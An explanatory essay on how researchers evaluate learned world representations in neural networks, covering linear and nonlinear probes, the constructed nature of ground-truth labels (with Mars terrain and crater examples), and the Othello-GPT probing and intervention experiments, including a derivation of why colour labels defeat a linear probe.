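# Evaluating learned world representations without a description-free ground truth

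## What a learned world representation is and what accuracy could mean

A learned world representation is a pattern in a trained neural network's internal numbers from which an observer can read some feature of the situation behind the network's inputs. A network that predicts moves in a board game may encode the positions of the pieces, and a network that steers a robot may encode the robot's location, even though nobody trained either network to report them. Researchers judge such a representation by comparing what they read from the network with a "ground truth", a set of reference values they treat as correct. Those values are always expressed in some vocabulary, such as board squares or metres from a wall, which raises the question of whether a representation could be accurate in a sense that needs no vocabulary.

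Reading networks in this way became common about ten years ago. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, place the most active years between 2016 and 2019. During those years, researchers tested whether they could recover word classes or sentence length from a network's intermediate layers. They found many kinds of information inside networks, but Barez and colleagues caution that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care.

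### Activations, states, labels and probes

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. A neural network turns the camera's image into commands for the motors. It does this in stages, each producing a list of numbers that the next stage takes as input. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations.

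Suppose an engineer wants to find out whether the activations contain the robot's position. The engineer draws a floor plan of the living room and records the position on it as two numbers, the distances east and north of one corner. A state is the condition of the modelled world at one moment, as a description like this one records it, so here a state is a point on the plan. A label is the state the engineer writes down for one image, such as 140 cm east and 210 cm north. The labels for all the images make up the ground truth.

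The engineer then trains a probe, a small separate model that predicts the label from the activations, while keeping the vacuum cleaner's own network frozen. A linear probe may use only a weighted sum of the activations. If a linear probe gives nearly the right position for images it was not trained on, the engineer concludes that the activations contain the position in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

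In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) ran an experiment of this sort on agents trained in simulated buildings to reach the spot where a given photograph was taken. The agents' only training signal was a reward for navigating well. The researchers then froze each network's encoder, the part that compares the camera image with the goal photograph, and used labels from the simulator to train a probe of about three million parameters to predict where the goal lay relative to the camera and how far the view had turned. For the best encoder trained by reward alone in the main comparison, the probe's prediction fell within 1 metre and 10 degrees of the label in 18.4 per cent of cases, and within 2 metres and 20 degrees in 41.6 per cent. Both figures come from the same activations and the same probe, and differ only in how much error the evaluators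 tolerated.

Such information can build up even in an agent without a camera. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans and colleagues trained agents without vision that reached their goals in 95.1 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar environments. The researchers also decoded detailed maps of free space from the agents' memory.

### The diagram of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

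The phrase "world model" has several meanings in AI research. The survey *World Models* (2026) applies it to systems that form a compact representation of an environment and also predict how that environment may evolve. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the present state, not of the effects of actions. Their definition also concerns a network's internals rather than its performance, because a program could correctly produce the next board state in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and few people would say that the table contains a model of the game.

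The definition uses spaces and functions between them. It starts with the world, W, which for the vacuum cleaner is the actual living room with the robot in it. An observation function, α, maps the world to the input space X. In the example, α is the camera, which turns the room at one moment into an image. Neither W nor α needs a mathematical description, and for a real room nobody could write one down.

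The network takes an image in the space X and computes motor signals in the space Y. To study what happens in between, Li and colleagues split the network at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns the image into activations, which form the space Z, and the second part, f₂, turns those activations into motor signals.

The diagram also includes the model, M, a space of simplified states, which here are the points of the floor plan. Two arrows point to M. The modelling function, φ, goes from W to M and maps the real room to the robot's position on the plan. The readout, g, which a probe supplies, goes from Z to M and computes a position from the activations.

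```
         f₁          f₂
    X ------->  Z ------->  Y
    ^           |
  α |           | g
    |           v
    W ------->  M
         φ
```

There are now two routes from the world to the model. One goes straight along the bottom: someone looks at the room and marks the robot's position on the plan. The other goes up through the camera, across through the first half of the network and down through the readout. The activations contain the world model M if both routes arrive at the same place, whatever the condition of the room:

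φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state of the world w.

If the robot stands 140 cm east and 210 cm north of the corner, φ gives (140, 210). If the readout gives (143, 206), the two results are 5 cm apart. Li and colleagues accept that real networks will satisfy the equation only approximately, and they let context determine how close is close enough. They also note that allowing an approximate match accommodates networks that rely partly on the model and partly on unrelated rules of thumb, so a good score need not mean the model explains everything the network does.

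The same scheme fits non-spatial cases. Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews contained a single neuron whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. Li and colleagues treat this as a model of the reviewer's state of mind.

| Part | Vacuum cleaner | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| World W | The living room and the robot | The writers, their feelings and the reviews |
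| Observation α | The camera | Writing and collecting reviews |
| Input X | Camera image | Review text |
| Activations Z | Intermediate numbers | Neuron values |
| Output Y | Motor signals | Next character |
| Model M | Position on the floor plan | Sentiment of the writer |
| Modelling function φ | Marking the position on the plan | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| Readout g | A weighted sum of activations, for example | The value of one neuron |

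### Why the functions must be simple

As it stands, the equation is too easy to satisfy. For any function g on the activations, we can define φ as the composition of camera, network and g. The two routes then agree by construction for every network, even an untrained one. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to come from classes of "simple" functions fixed in advance.

The readout function g is restricted partly so that its success can be credited to the network. An extremely complicated g may find the robot in the image by itself, and its success would then show only that the image held enough information and that the network had preserved it. The usual restriction is to linear functions. A stricter one allows only the value of a single neuron, and a looser one allows a small neural network with a fixed number of units. Further conditions, which Li and colleagues call "learned" and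 "emergent", exclude models that are already present in the input or that the output task more or less requires.

Restricting φ is harder. When the world is itself mathematical, as for a network that adds numbers on a clock face, the evaluator can choose from familiar classes of simple mathematical functions. A living room has no formula to which the evaluator could apply a formula for the position. For such cases, Li and colleagues use functions that are "human-interpretable", which means that someone can describe them in terms a person can reasonably understand. They concede that this class is vague, and that properties such as being grammatical or socially toxic are hard to define exactly. In practice, people supply the values of φ by looking at cases and labelling them.

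This is a sensible working rule, but a network might represent, in a very simple form, some condition of the room for which people have no ready concept. No human-interpretable φ would pick out that condition, so the representation would not count as a world model under the definition.

### Where the description enters

The room, the camera and the trained network exist independently of any evaluation, but the evaluator has to choose M and φ. Here the evaluator chooses a floor plan as the model, sets its scale, and decides to record the robot's position. Another evaluator with the same robot could record which room it is in, or its distance from the charging station. Each choice gives a different M, φ and set of labels, and the same activations may score well on one set and badly on another. The readout g also depends on the choice, because the evaluator trains it to predict those labels.

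The term "ground truth" can hide this because it suggests something that already exists and only has to be found. In remote sensing, it literally means measurements taken on site, as opposed to interpretations of data collected from a distance. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) argues that a ground truth in machine learning also results from many decisions about data, variables and labels, and that researchers could always have built a different one. The diagram supports this. Even when a simulator supplies labels precise to the millimetre, somebody had to decide which of its variables to compare with the network.

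### Presence, use and correctness

People who claim that a network "represents" the robot's position may mean that the information is present in the activations, that the network uses it, or that it is correct. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Activations can contain more or less information about a state. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines encoding through mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the state. It separates this from decodability, which requires a readout from a stated family to recover the state within a stated error. A state can be encoded without being decodable. For example, if an activation raises the probability that the robot is in the left half of the room from 50% to 55%, it carries some information, but no readout of that activation alone will be right much more than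 half the time. Decodability also depends on the format of the information. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear readout cannot extract it until the brain has processed the signals further. A probe score therefore depends on both the activations and the type of probe.

A network uses information only if that information affects what the network goes on to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a case from human vision, where researchers can decode a seen object's category across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case in robot control networks that follow written instructions. The researchers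 kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. A linear probe recovered the newly named object almost perfectly from two of these networks, yet in simulation the same two networks sent the robot toward the old object in 86.5 and 96.5 per cent of trials, and toward the new one in 13.0 and 1.3 per cent. The probe read the activations belonging to the words of the instruction, where one would expect some trace of the object's name, but the robot still mostly failed to act on that information. Li and colleagues have a separate "causal" condition for use, which researchers test by deliberately changing activations.

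A representation is correct when its content matches what it represents. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines activations as representing whatever value a given readout extracts from them, and as misrepresenting when that value differs from the true one. The amount of information in the activations cannot by itself reveal such an error. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries exactly as much information about the object as anyone else's but still misrepresents its location.

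The same could happen to the vacuum cleaner if someone fitted a lens that swaps left and right. The robot would steer the wrong way. But as long as its activations still differed from place to place, a new probe trained on them would learn to undo the swap and output the right positions. A probe can therefore score highly even when the robot's representation of where things are is wrong, judged by how the robot uses it to steer.

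In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding gives three separate criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the network to treat an input as having a label that it does not have. In one invented example, a language model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Calling this an error presupposes that "waltzes" is a noun, and Harding explicitly assumes that every input has a "true label distribution", the correct probability for each label. The assumption is reasonable for a method of testing networks, but it means that the method starts with labels and does not explain what makes them true.

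### Two claims about accuracy

Evaluators choose how to describe the world, but they do not decide which descriptions are correct. Once the engineer has chosen the corner, the directions, the unit and the point on the robot from which to measure, the robot's actual location determines the correct label. If the robot stands 140 cm from the wall and the label is 190, the label is wrong, and a readout of 140 is right even though it will be marked down. This is consistent with the argument that people construct ground truths, because constructing a scale does not determine the readings on it.

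The claim that one could measure rightness with no label at all is different and much stronger. Such description-free accuracy would be a match between the activations and the world that one could state or measure without choosing any variables, frame, grain or vocabulary. In the equation, an evaluator can compare the two sides because both are points in M. Without M, the diagram also loses φ and g, leaving only a living room, a camera and a network. An evaluator cannot subtract the activations from the living room or count the places where they agree, because only the activations are a list of numbers. Anyone who believes in description-free accuracy therefore has to say what would replace M.

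This question is related to older disagreements in philosophy. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) contrast metaphysical realism with pragmatism. A realist believes that the world has one structure, independent of any observer, and that a good model corresponds to it. A pragmatist judges a model by how well it serves the purposes of the system that has it. Bosch and colleagues think pragmatism is closer to the practice of cognitive science, but they do not try to settle the dispute. Realists and pragmatists disagree about whether one choice of M is inherently better than all others, but both can accept that, once the floor plan is chosen, the robot is either at the marked spot or somewhere else.

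## Choosing the description to score against

Before scoring the robot's representation of its position, the evaluator has to decide which variables to record, in which frame of reference and how finely, who or what will assign the values, and what to do with cases that no value fits well. These choices make up the description.

If the only variable the engineer records is the vacuum cleaner's position, a network can score low and still hold information about the cleaner's surroundings. For example, it may hold only the distance to the nearest obstacle, which could be enough to avoid collisions.

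The frame of reference can matter more than it seems to. The engineer measures from a corner of the room, while Monaci and colleagues, in the navigation experiment, recorded where the goal lay relative to the camera. Suppose the robot stands at (x, y) and faces in the direction θ, measured anticlockwise from east, and the charging station stands at (a, b). The distance by which the station lies ahead of the robot is then

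(a − x) cos θ + (b − y) sin θ.

Measuring from another corner of the room or in inches instead of centimetres only shifts or rescales the labels, and a linear probe with a constant term can adjust for that. The formula above multiplies the position by the sine and cosine of the heading, which no weighted sum of x, y and θ can do. A network that stores only those three numbers would therefore pass a linear test in the room's frame but fail one in the robot's frame, even though anyone who knows the station's position can calculate the robot-frame labels from the room-frame ones.

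There is also a limit to how detailed a useful description can be. A robot 30 cm wide has no position to the nearest millimetre until someone says which point on the robot to measure. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, uses "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that remains because a quantity's definition has only finite detail. In practice, no measurement of the quantity can be more certain than this. Teller, in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, argues against the assumption that there is one true number for a reading to be close to, even when the reading comes from a thermometer. People who call a reading accurate to a tenth of a degree presumably mean that it is within a tenth of a degree of such a number.

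Decisions about borderline cases easily go unrecorded. *Position* describes a popular dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous based on a North American field guide. Whoever prepared it put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the dataset does not identify them. This rule is prudent for someone who intends to eat the mushrooms, but it is a defect when scoring a classifier, because a classifier that correctly recognises a harmless mushroom from this group is marked wrong.

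### Who or what assigns the labels

In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Charlotte Högberg, Ericka Johnson and Kiri Wagstaff claim that people construct every ground truth. They support this by going through four sources of labels: measurement, expert judgement, crowds and simulation.

Even measurement, which appears to leave the least room for opinion, depends on somebody's choice of instrument, resolution, location and timing, and the budget may influence all of these. In the 1990s, MNIST's creators shrank its images of handwritten digits from 128 × 128 to 28 × 28 pixels because computers were weak. Anyone using a classifier trained on MNIST today still has to shrink new scans to that size.

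Experts supply labels where a case needs interpretation. In one project, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices, and the developers treated the painted images as the true values. But radiologists disagree about the same scan, and one radiologist may read it differently a second time.

For tasks that need no special training, researchers often pay a crowd to label data. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked whether images in the ImageNet collection showed a given concept, and its creators kept the images on which enough workers agreed. A majority vote usually discards the record of disagreement. If six people out of ten read a sentence as sarcastic, the ground truth could be "sarcastic" or "60 per cent sarcastic", and a network that has learned the ambiguity will do better on the second. Some projects use a crowd but rely on experts for the final check.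 For example, a volunteer project on Mars terrain, hosted by Zooniverse, scores its models against labels from NASA specialists.

Simulated and synthetic data come with labels because the people who make the data decide what goes into them. For example, researchers who insert artificial nodules into real lung scans know where the nodules are. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, argues that we can judge such data only by how well they serve their purpose, and no longer by how well they match reality. In one of Offenhuber's examples, researchers generate brain scans showing a rare tumour, train a model on them, then test whether it recognises real tumours. That test still needs real scans that somebody has labelled, so the comparison with reality still happens, but later.

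### Fourteen terrain classes or five

One case in *Position* shows how much the choice of grain can change a score. Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020) describe a network that classifies the ground in images from a camera orbiting Mars in *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*. They wanted to identify terrain that might endanger a European rover. People labelled about 1,500 image squares, each covering 128 by 128 metres, and the network learned to assign a class to every pixel. The classes divided bedrock and loose ground by roughness and texture, and wind-formed ripples by size and continuity, with another class for boulder fields.

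According to *Position*, a classifier that distinguished 14 terrain types reached 74 per cent accuracy. The researchers then reassigned the same pixels to 5 coarser classes, and a newly trained classifier reached 92 per cent. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff conclude that nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing what it will be used for. Mission planners have to decide how accurate the map must be and which distinctions between terrains they need.

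Merging classes can raise accuracy even when the classifier has not improved. Let y be a pixel's label, ŷ the classifier's prediction, and m the function that maps each fine class to its coarse class.

1. If ŷ = y, then m(ŷ) = m(y).
2. Every answer that was right before the merger is therefore right after it, so the proportion of right answers cannot fall.

Merging classes raises accuracy by the proportion of pixels on which the classifier had confused two of the merged classes. Merging all the classes into one gives 100 per cent accuracy, but the labels then give no information about Mars.

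The proof assumes that the classifier's answers stay the same. A classifier retrained on the coarse labels gives new answers, which may be better because the task is simpler, or worse because the training labels carry less information. If the investigators retrained the classifier, arithmetic alone may not explain the 18 points.

The developers, Barrett and colleagues, give a different account. They attribute both figures, 74.15 and 92.33 per cent, to the "final run of the model", scored once on the full list of classes and once on grouped classes. They also report them as mean intersection over union rather than accuracy. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the model and the labellers put in the class by the number that at least one of them put there. It then averages the results across classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

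If both figures come from one run, the regrouping accounts for the whole gain. But the proof above did not guarantee a gain on this measure. For example, a model might correctly label all 10 pixels of class A and all 100 pixels of class C, but mislabel 50 of the 100 pixels of class B as C. Its accuracy is 76 per cent and its mean intersection over union is 72 per cent. Merging A with B leaves the accuracy at 76 per cent but lowers the mean intersection over union to 61 per cent.

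On Mars the figure rose because most of the confusion was between classes in the same group. Barrett and colleagues suggest that many surface types shade into one another, so no list of discrete classes could separate them fully reliably. They also checked the model at a set of sample locations. It was right at 53 per cent when they judged individual pixels, 72 per cent when they judged the landscape of the area as a whole, and 88 per cent when they also grouped the classes. The 88 per cent figure doesn't help a planner who needs to tell smooth bedrock from rough bedrock, because it doesn't measure how well the model separates them.

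### Whether a constructed ground truth can be objective

*Position* answers several objections. It argues that datasets are not simply the best representations of natural facts, because different steps and different people would have produced a different dataset. It also rejects the idea that experts are perfect oracles or neutral sensors, because their judgements vary. It accepts that more data, or more kinds of data, might improve a model, but argues that this would not remove the dependence on choices. It acknowledges that documenting those choices takes work, but considers the work necessary.

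The reply about experts is strong because it rests on observed disagreement. The reply about natural facts is weaker because two maps of a city also result from different decisions, yet both can show the streets correctly.

The same gap appears in the paper's central argument that making a ground truth is "contingent, and therefore subjective". This is true but modest if "subjective" means only that people made choices. As another of the paper's Mars cases illustrates, contingency does not imply subjectivity in the stronger sense that a label's correctness depends on what people think.

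*New Craters on Mars* (2022) is a catalogue of impacts from the last few decades. It counts a crater as "fresh" only if the crater is missing from one image and present in a later image of the same place. Wagstaff, Daubar and colleagues (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Observational Biases When Detecting New Impacts*, trained a classifier on known fresh craters and reviewed its 1,000 most confident candidates. Of these, 169 met the definition, including 70 that were new to the catalogue. Another 465 looked fresh, but the archive held no earlier image without the crater. Gao, Daubar and colleagues, in *Using Machine Learning to Complement New Martian Crater Inventories*, had counted 461 such features in a preliminary review and considered them almost certainly recent, since the marks around an impact fade over decades. They proposed searching images from older orbiters for the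 missing evidence, which means that a crater's label could change because someone found an old image, even if nothing on Mars had changed.

So people chose the definition, and which craters meet it depends partly on which photographs are available. But whether an old photograph shows bare ground at a given spot is not a matter of opinion. *Position* accepts that the definition probably excludes some "genuinely fresh" craters, which makes sense only if craters have ages that a dataset can get wrong.

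Later observations can also show that a label is wrong. When Wagstaff and colleagues obtained sharper images of their 70 new finds, one site had no crater. Dark blotches had appeared there by May 2017 and disappeared by April 2019, and the researchers suspect that wind had moved bright dust. They removed the site from their list, although it had passed their review. They also had reason to think the whole catalogue was biased. Known impacts cluster in dusty regions, where they leave conspicuous dark marks, but impacts should be just as frequent on rocky ground. The classifier was 97.5 per cent accurate on held-out examples, but its highest-confidence finds had the same bias.

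Paul Boghossian's book *Fear of Knowledge* separates two ideas that the word "constructed" can confuse. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one is that our needs and interests determine which scheme of description we adopt, and the other is that there are no facts independent of our describing the world in some way. Boghossian argues that the first gives no support to the second. The reviewer finds this compelling, but complains that Boghossian ignores replies by some of the philosophers he criticises. John Searle, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, uses Mount Everest as an example. He says that people had to choose the word "mountain", but given that vocabulary, it is an objective fact that Everest is a mountain and not a giraffe. The science of measurement takes a similar approach. A presentation published by IMEKO, the International Measurement Confederation,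 quotes the standard definition of a true value as one "consistent with the definition of a quantity".

Some facts depend on people, and Boghossian grants this for money, priests and presidents. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that ground truth in computer science does not exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. The paper is mainly about social categories, where the claim has some force because people adopt the categories available to them and change those categories by doing so. For craters, the claim is true of the list of labels but not of the craters themselves. Part of the disagreement may be verbal, because a label cannot be wrong if "ground truth" means whatever the labellers wrote down. Offenhuber notes that some researchers use the term this way, while others use it for the best available check against the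 world.

*Position* recommends building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. This advice still holds, since it makes just as much sense to someone who thinks each ground truth can be objectively right or wrong.

### Why games and simulations seem exempt

A board game seems to avoid most of these difficulties. Its rules determine what is on every square after any legal sequence of moves, so a short program can compute the modelling function, which for a living room depends on a person with a tape measure. The resulting labels have no measurement error, expert disagreement or borderline cases.

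The rules of a game do not determine which facts about it to record. In tic-tac-toe, an evaluator could record the order of the moves, the contents of the nine squares, or whether the player to move can force a win. All three descriptions are correct under the rules, but a probe may recover one and not another. In chess, a diagram of the pieces does not fully determine which moves are legal, because the right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved. In Othello, an evaluator can record each disc by its color or by whether it belongs to the player to move.

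A program that simulates a robot in a building stores the robot's coordinates because its programmers found them convenient. A network that receives only camera images, not these coordinates, may do its task just as well with some other description of the building.

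## Training and scoring a probe: the Othello experiments

The board game Othello has become a standard test case for probes because several teams have examined the same network with different labels. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this network and named it Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model that uses the vacuum cleaner as its example.

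In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move must pass. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out who owns them takes some calculation because a disc can change colour many times in a game.

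Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has eight layers, each of which produces 512 activations after every move. It takes a list of the squares where players have placed discs and predicts the next move. Nobody gave it the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, down from 93.29 per cent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded all games opening on square C5, a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

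### The probing procedure

To train a probe, the evaluator runs the network on many games and stores the activations of one layer after each move. A short program replays the same moves and labels each square with what is on it. The evaluator then sets some of the data aside for scoring. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80 per cent of the pairs of activations and labels to training and 20 per cent to scoring. This kind of split can put positions from the same game in both sets, which later teams avoided by setting aside whole games.

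For each square, a linear probe multiplies the 512 activations by a table of weights and obtains three scores, one for each possible label. It turns the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)).

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. This loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If the probe gives "empty" 70 per cent, "black" 20 per cent and "white" 10 per cent, the loss is 0.36 when the square is empty and 1.61 when it holds a black disc.

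The usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out squares for which the probe's most probable label is correct. Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. For example, only a few discs change colour on each move, so a probe for "flipped in this move" could score well by always predicting "no". Researchers then often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of "yes" predictions that are correct and the share of true cases that the probe finds.

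A probe's accuracy needs a baseline, and the simplest is a constant guess. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty. Othello-GPT's input is 1 to 59 moves long, so on average 30 squares are empty, and always guessing "empty" is right about 47 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues report 52.95 per cent for this guess. By this arithmetic that must be its error rate, although a footnote in their paper puts the error at 47 per cent.

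A better comparison is a probe trained on the same network while its weights are still random. Even random weights preserve some information about the input, which the probe may be able to use. If the trained network scores much higher, training has probably made the board easier to read. Evaluators can also train the probe to predict arbitrary labels, which is called a control task, to measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

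### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty, as most people would. Their best linear probe, at the third layer, reached only 79.6 per cent accuracy, while linear probes on the untrained network scored between 71 and 73 per cent.

Li and colleagues then tried a small neural network as the probe, with one hidden layer between the activations and the three scores. Its accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent at the seventh layer of the trained network. It stayed below 75 per cent on the untrained network, so the probe's extra power could not explain the improvement. They concluded that the trained network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

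A high probe score shows only that the information is present. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a sceptical argument that applies here. A network that predicts the products of a complex process will almost inevitably contain quantities that correlate with the process, so correlation alone does not make a quantity a representation. They add that, according to recent philosophical work, a representation must also play a causal role in what the network does.

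Li and colleagues tested this by intervention. They chose a square and changed the activations x step by step until the probe reported a different disc on it. Each step followed the rule

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α is the step size and L is the cross-entropy loss for the altered board. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth or so onwards, since later layers could otherwise restore the original board. If the network uses what the probe reads, its predictions should then match the moves that are legal on the altered board.

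To score each intervention, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. Across 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 tests, on boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it. These boards never appeared in the training games, so the network could hardly have learned responses to them individually.

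### Mine, yours and empty

Neel Nanda suspected that the nonlinear result had a simpler description. While examining individual neurons, he noticed that some responded on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, but to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. In 2023, he reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear probe could read the board if the labels recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move.

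Researchers had disagreed beforehand about whether the representation was linear. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, a prominent researcher on the internals of neural networks, had predicted that Li's probe was computing something from a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea more thoroughly on the weights that Li and colleagues had released. They labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", with black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs as "mine" on even-numbered moves. They had 3.5 million games for training, though the probes needed only about 100,000 samples. On 1,000 new games, linear probes reached at most 75.0 per cent accuracy with the black and white labels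 and 99.6 per cent with the new labels.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found almost the same gap in an eight-layer network of their own. They consider the new labels more natural because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players and refer only to a player's own discs and the opponent's. The table gives Li's error rates as accuracies for comparison.

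| Study | Labels | Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear, untrained | 73.3% | 72.4% | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear, trained | 78.1% | 79.6% | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Nonlinear, untrained | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 73.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Nonlinear, trained | 88.7% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
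| Hazineh and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear, trained | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.9% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Mine, yours, empty | Linear, trained | 90.8% | 97.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The untrained baselines are less consistent. Nanda and colleagues report only 34 to 37 per cent accuracy for theirs, which is a poor baseline because always guessing "empty" would do better. Their more useful baseline, guessing the most common label for each square at each stage of the game, is 61.8 per cent accurate.

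The new labels also simplified interventions. A linear probe has one list of weights for each label, which defines a direction in activation space. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

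The network's activations also contain information about changes to the board. A linear probe trained to detect which discs had just been flipped reached an F1 score of 97.1 per cent. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations reduced the errors, measured against a board altered to match, from 1.69 to 0.49.

The board represented in the network does not account for all its predictions. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to predict legal moves. But changing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

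Hazineh and colleagues found cases where a probe could read the board from a network's activations, but changing that representation had little effect on the network's predictions. Their interventions worked best in the middle layers and in early positions, and had no visible effect in the last two layers, where the probe was near its most accurate. They also trained single-layer networks, which predicted legal moves at least about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from these networks as accurately as from the first layer of larger ones, but changing the board representation did not alter the predicted moves as expected. For those networks, the probe score alone would have been misleading about what the network uses.

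### Why the linear probe stopped near 75 per cent

The gap follows from a simple relation between the two sets of labels. Take a square with a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t.

| Owner of the disc, m | Player to move, t | Colour, c |
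|---|---|---|
| Mine, +1 | Black, +1 | Black, +1 |
| Mine, +1 | White, −1 | White, −1 |
| Yours, −1 | Black, +1 | White, −1 |
| Yours, −1 | White, −1 | Black, +1 |

Suppose the activations contain m and t, and a linear probe tries to recover the colour from them. It computes a score s = am + bt + d, where a, b and d are constants, and answers "black" if s is positive and "white" if s is negative. To be right about both kinds of black disc, it needs

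a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0.

Adding these gives 2d > 0. To be right about both kinds of white disc, it needs

a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0,

which add up to 2d < 0. No number d can satisfy both conditions, so no weighted sum of m and t gives the right colour in all four cases.

A weighted sum can be right in three of the four cases. For instance, the score m + t − 1 fails only when White is about to move and the disc is the opponent's. But training with cross-entropy does not lead to this solution if the four cases are equally common. Half the discs with m = +1 are then black and half are white, and the same is true for m = −1 and for each value of t. The average loss is lowest when a, b and d are all zero, and the probe gives each colour a probability of one half.

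This makes it possible to estimate the score roughly. About 47 per cent of squares are empty and 53 per cent are occupied. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc should score

0.47 + 0.53/2 ≈ 0.735.

This is very close to the 73.3 per cent that linear probes scored on the first layer of Li's untrained network, and slightly below the roughly 75 per cent that later studies found for trained networks. The difference may arise because a player gains discs with every move. If the player who has just moved owns 53 per cent of the discs on average, guessing that player's colour would raise the score to about 75 per cent. Li's best linear score, 79.6 per cent, is harder to explain, and Nanda and colleagues did not reproduce it on the same weights.

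The derivation assumes that colour is available only through m and t. A network could also store colour separately, and a linear probe would then find it. The low score is therefore evidence that Othello-GPT has no accurate linear representation of black and white that holds across both players' turns.

Nanda tested the explanation by training one linear probe on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered moves, still with black and white labels. Within each group t is almost always constant, so colour is either m or its opposite. Both probes were nearly perfect. The probe for black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns once Nanda swapped its two colours.

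The same relation explains why the nonlinear probe succeeded. Its hidden units can replace negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. Two such units are enough to compute the product, since

m × t = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

whenever m and t are each +1 or −1. Nanda suggests that Li's probe learned to combine the two factors in some such way. If so, part of what looked like a nonlinear representation was a calculation inside the probe.

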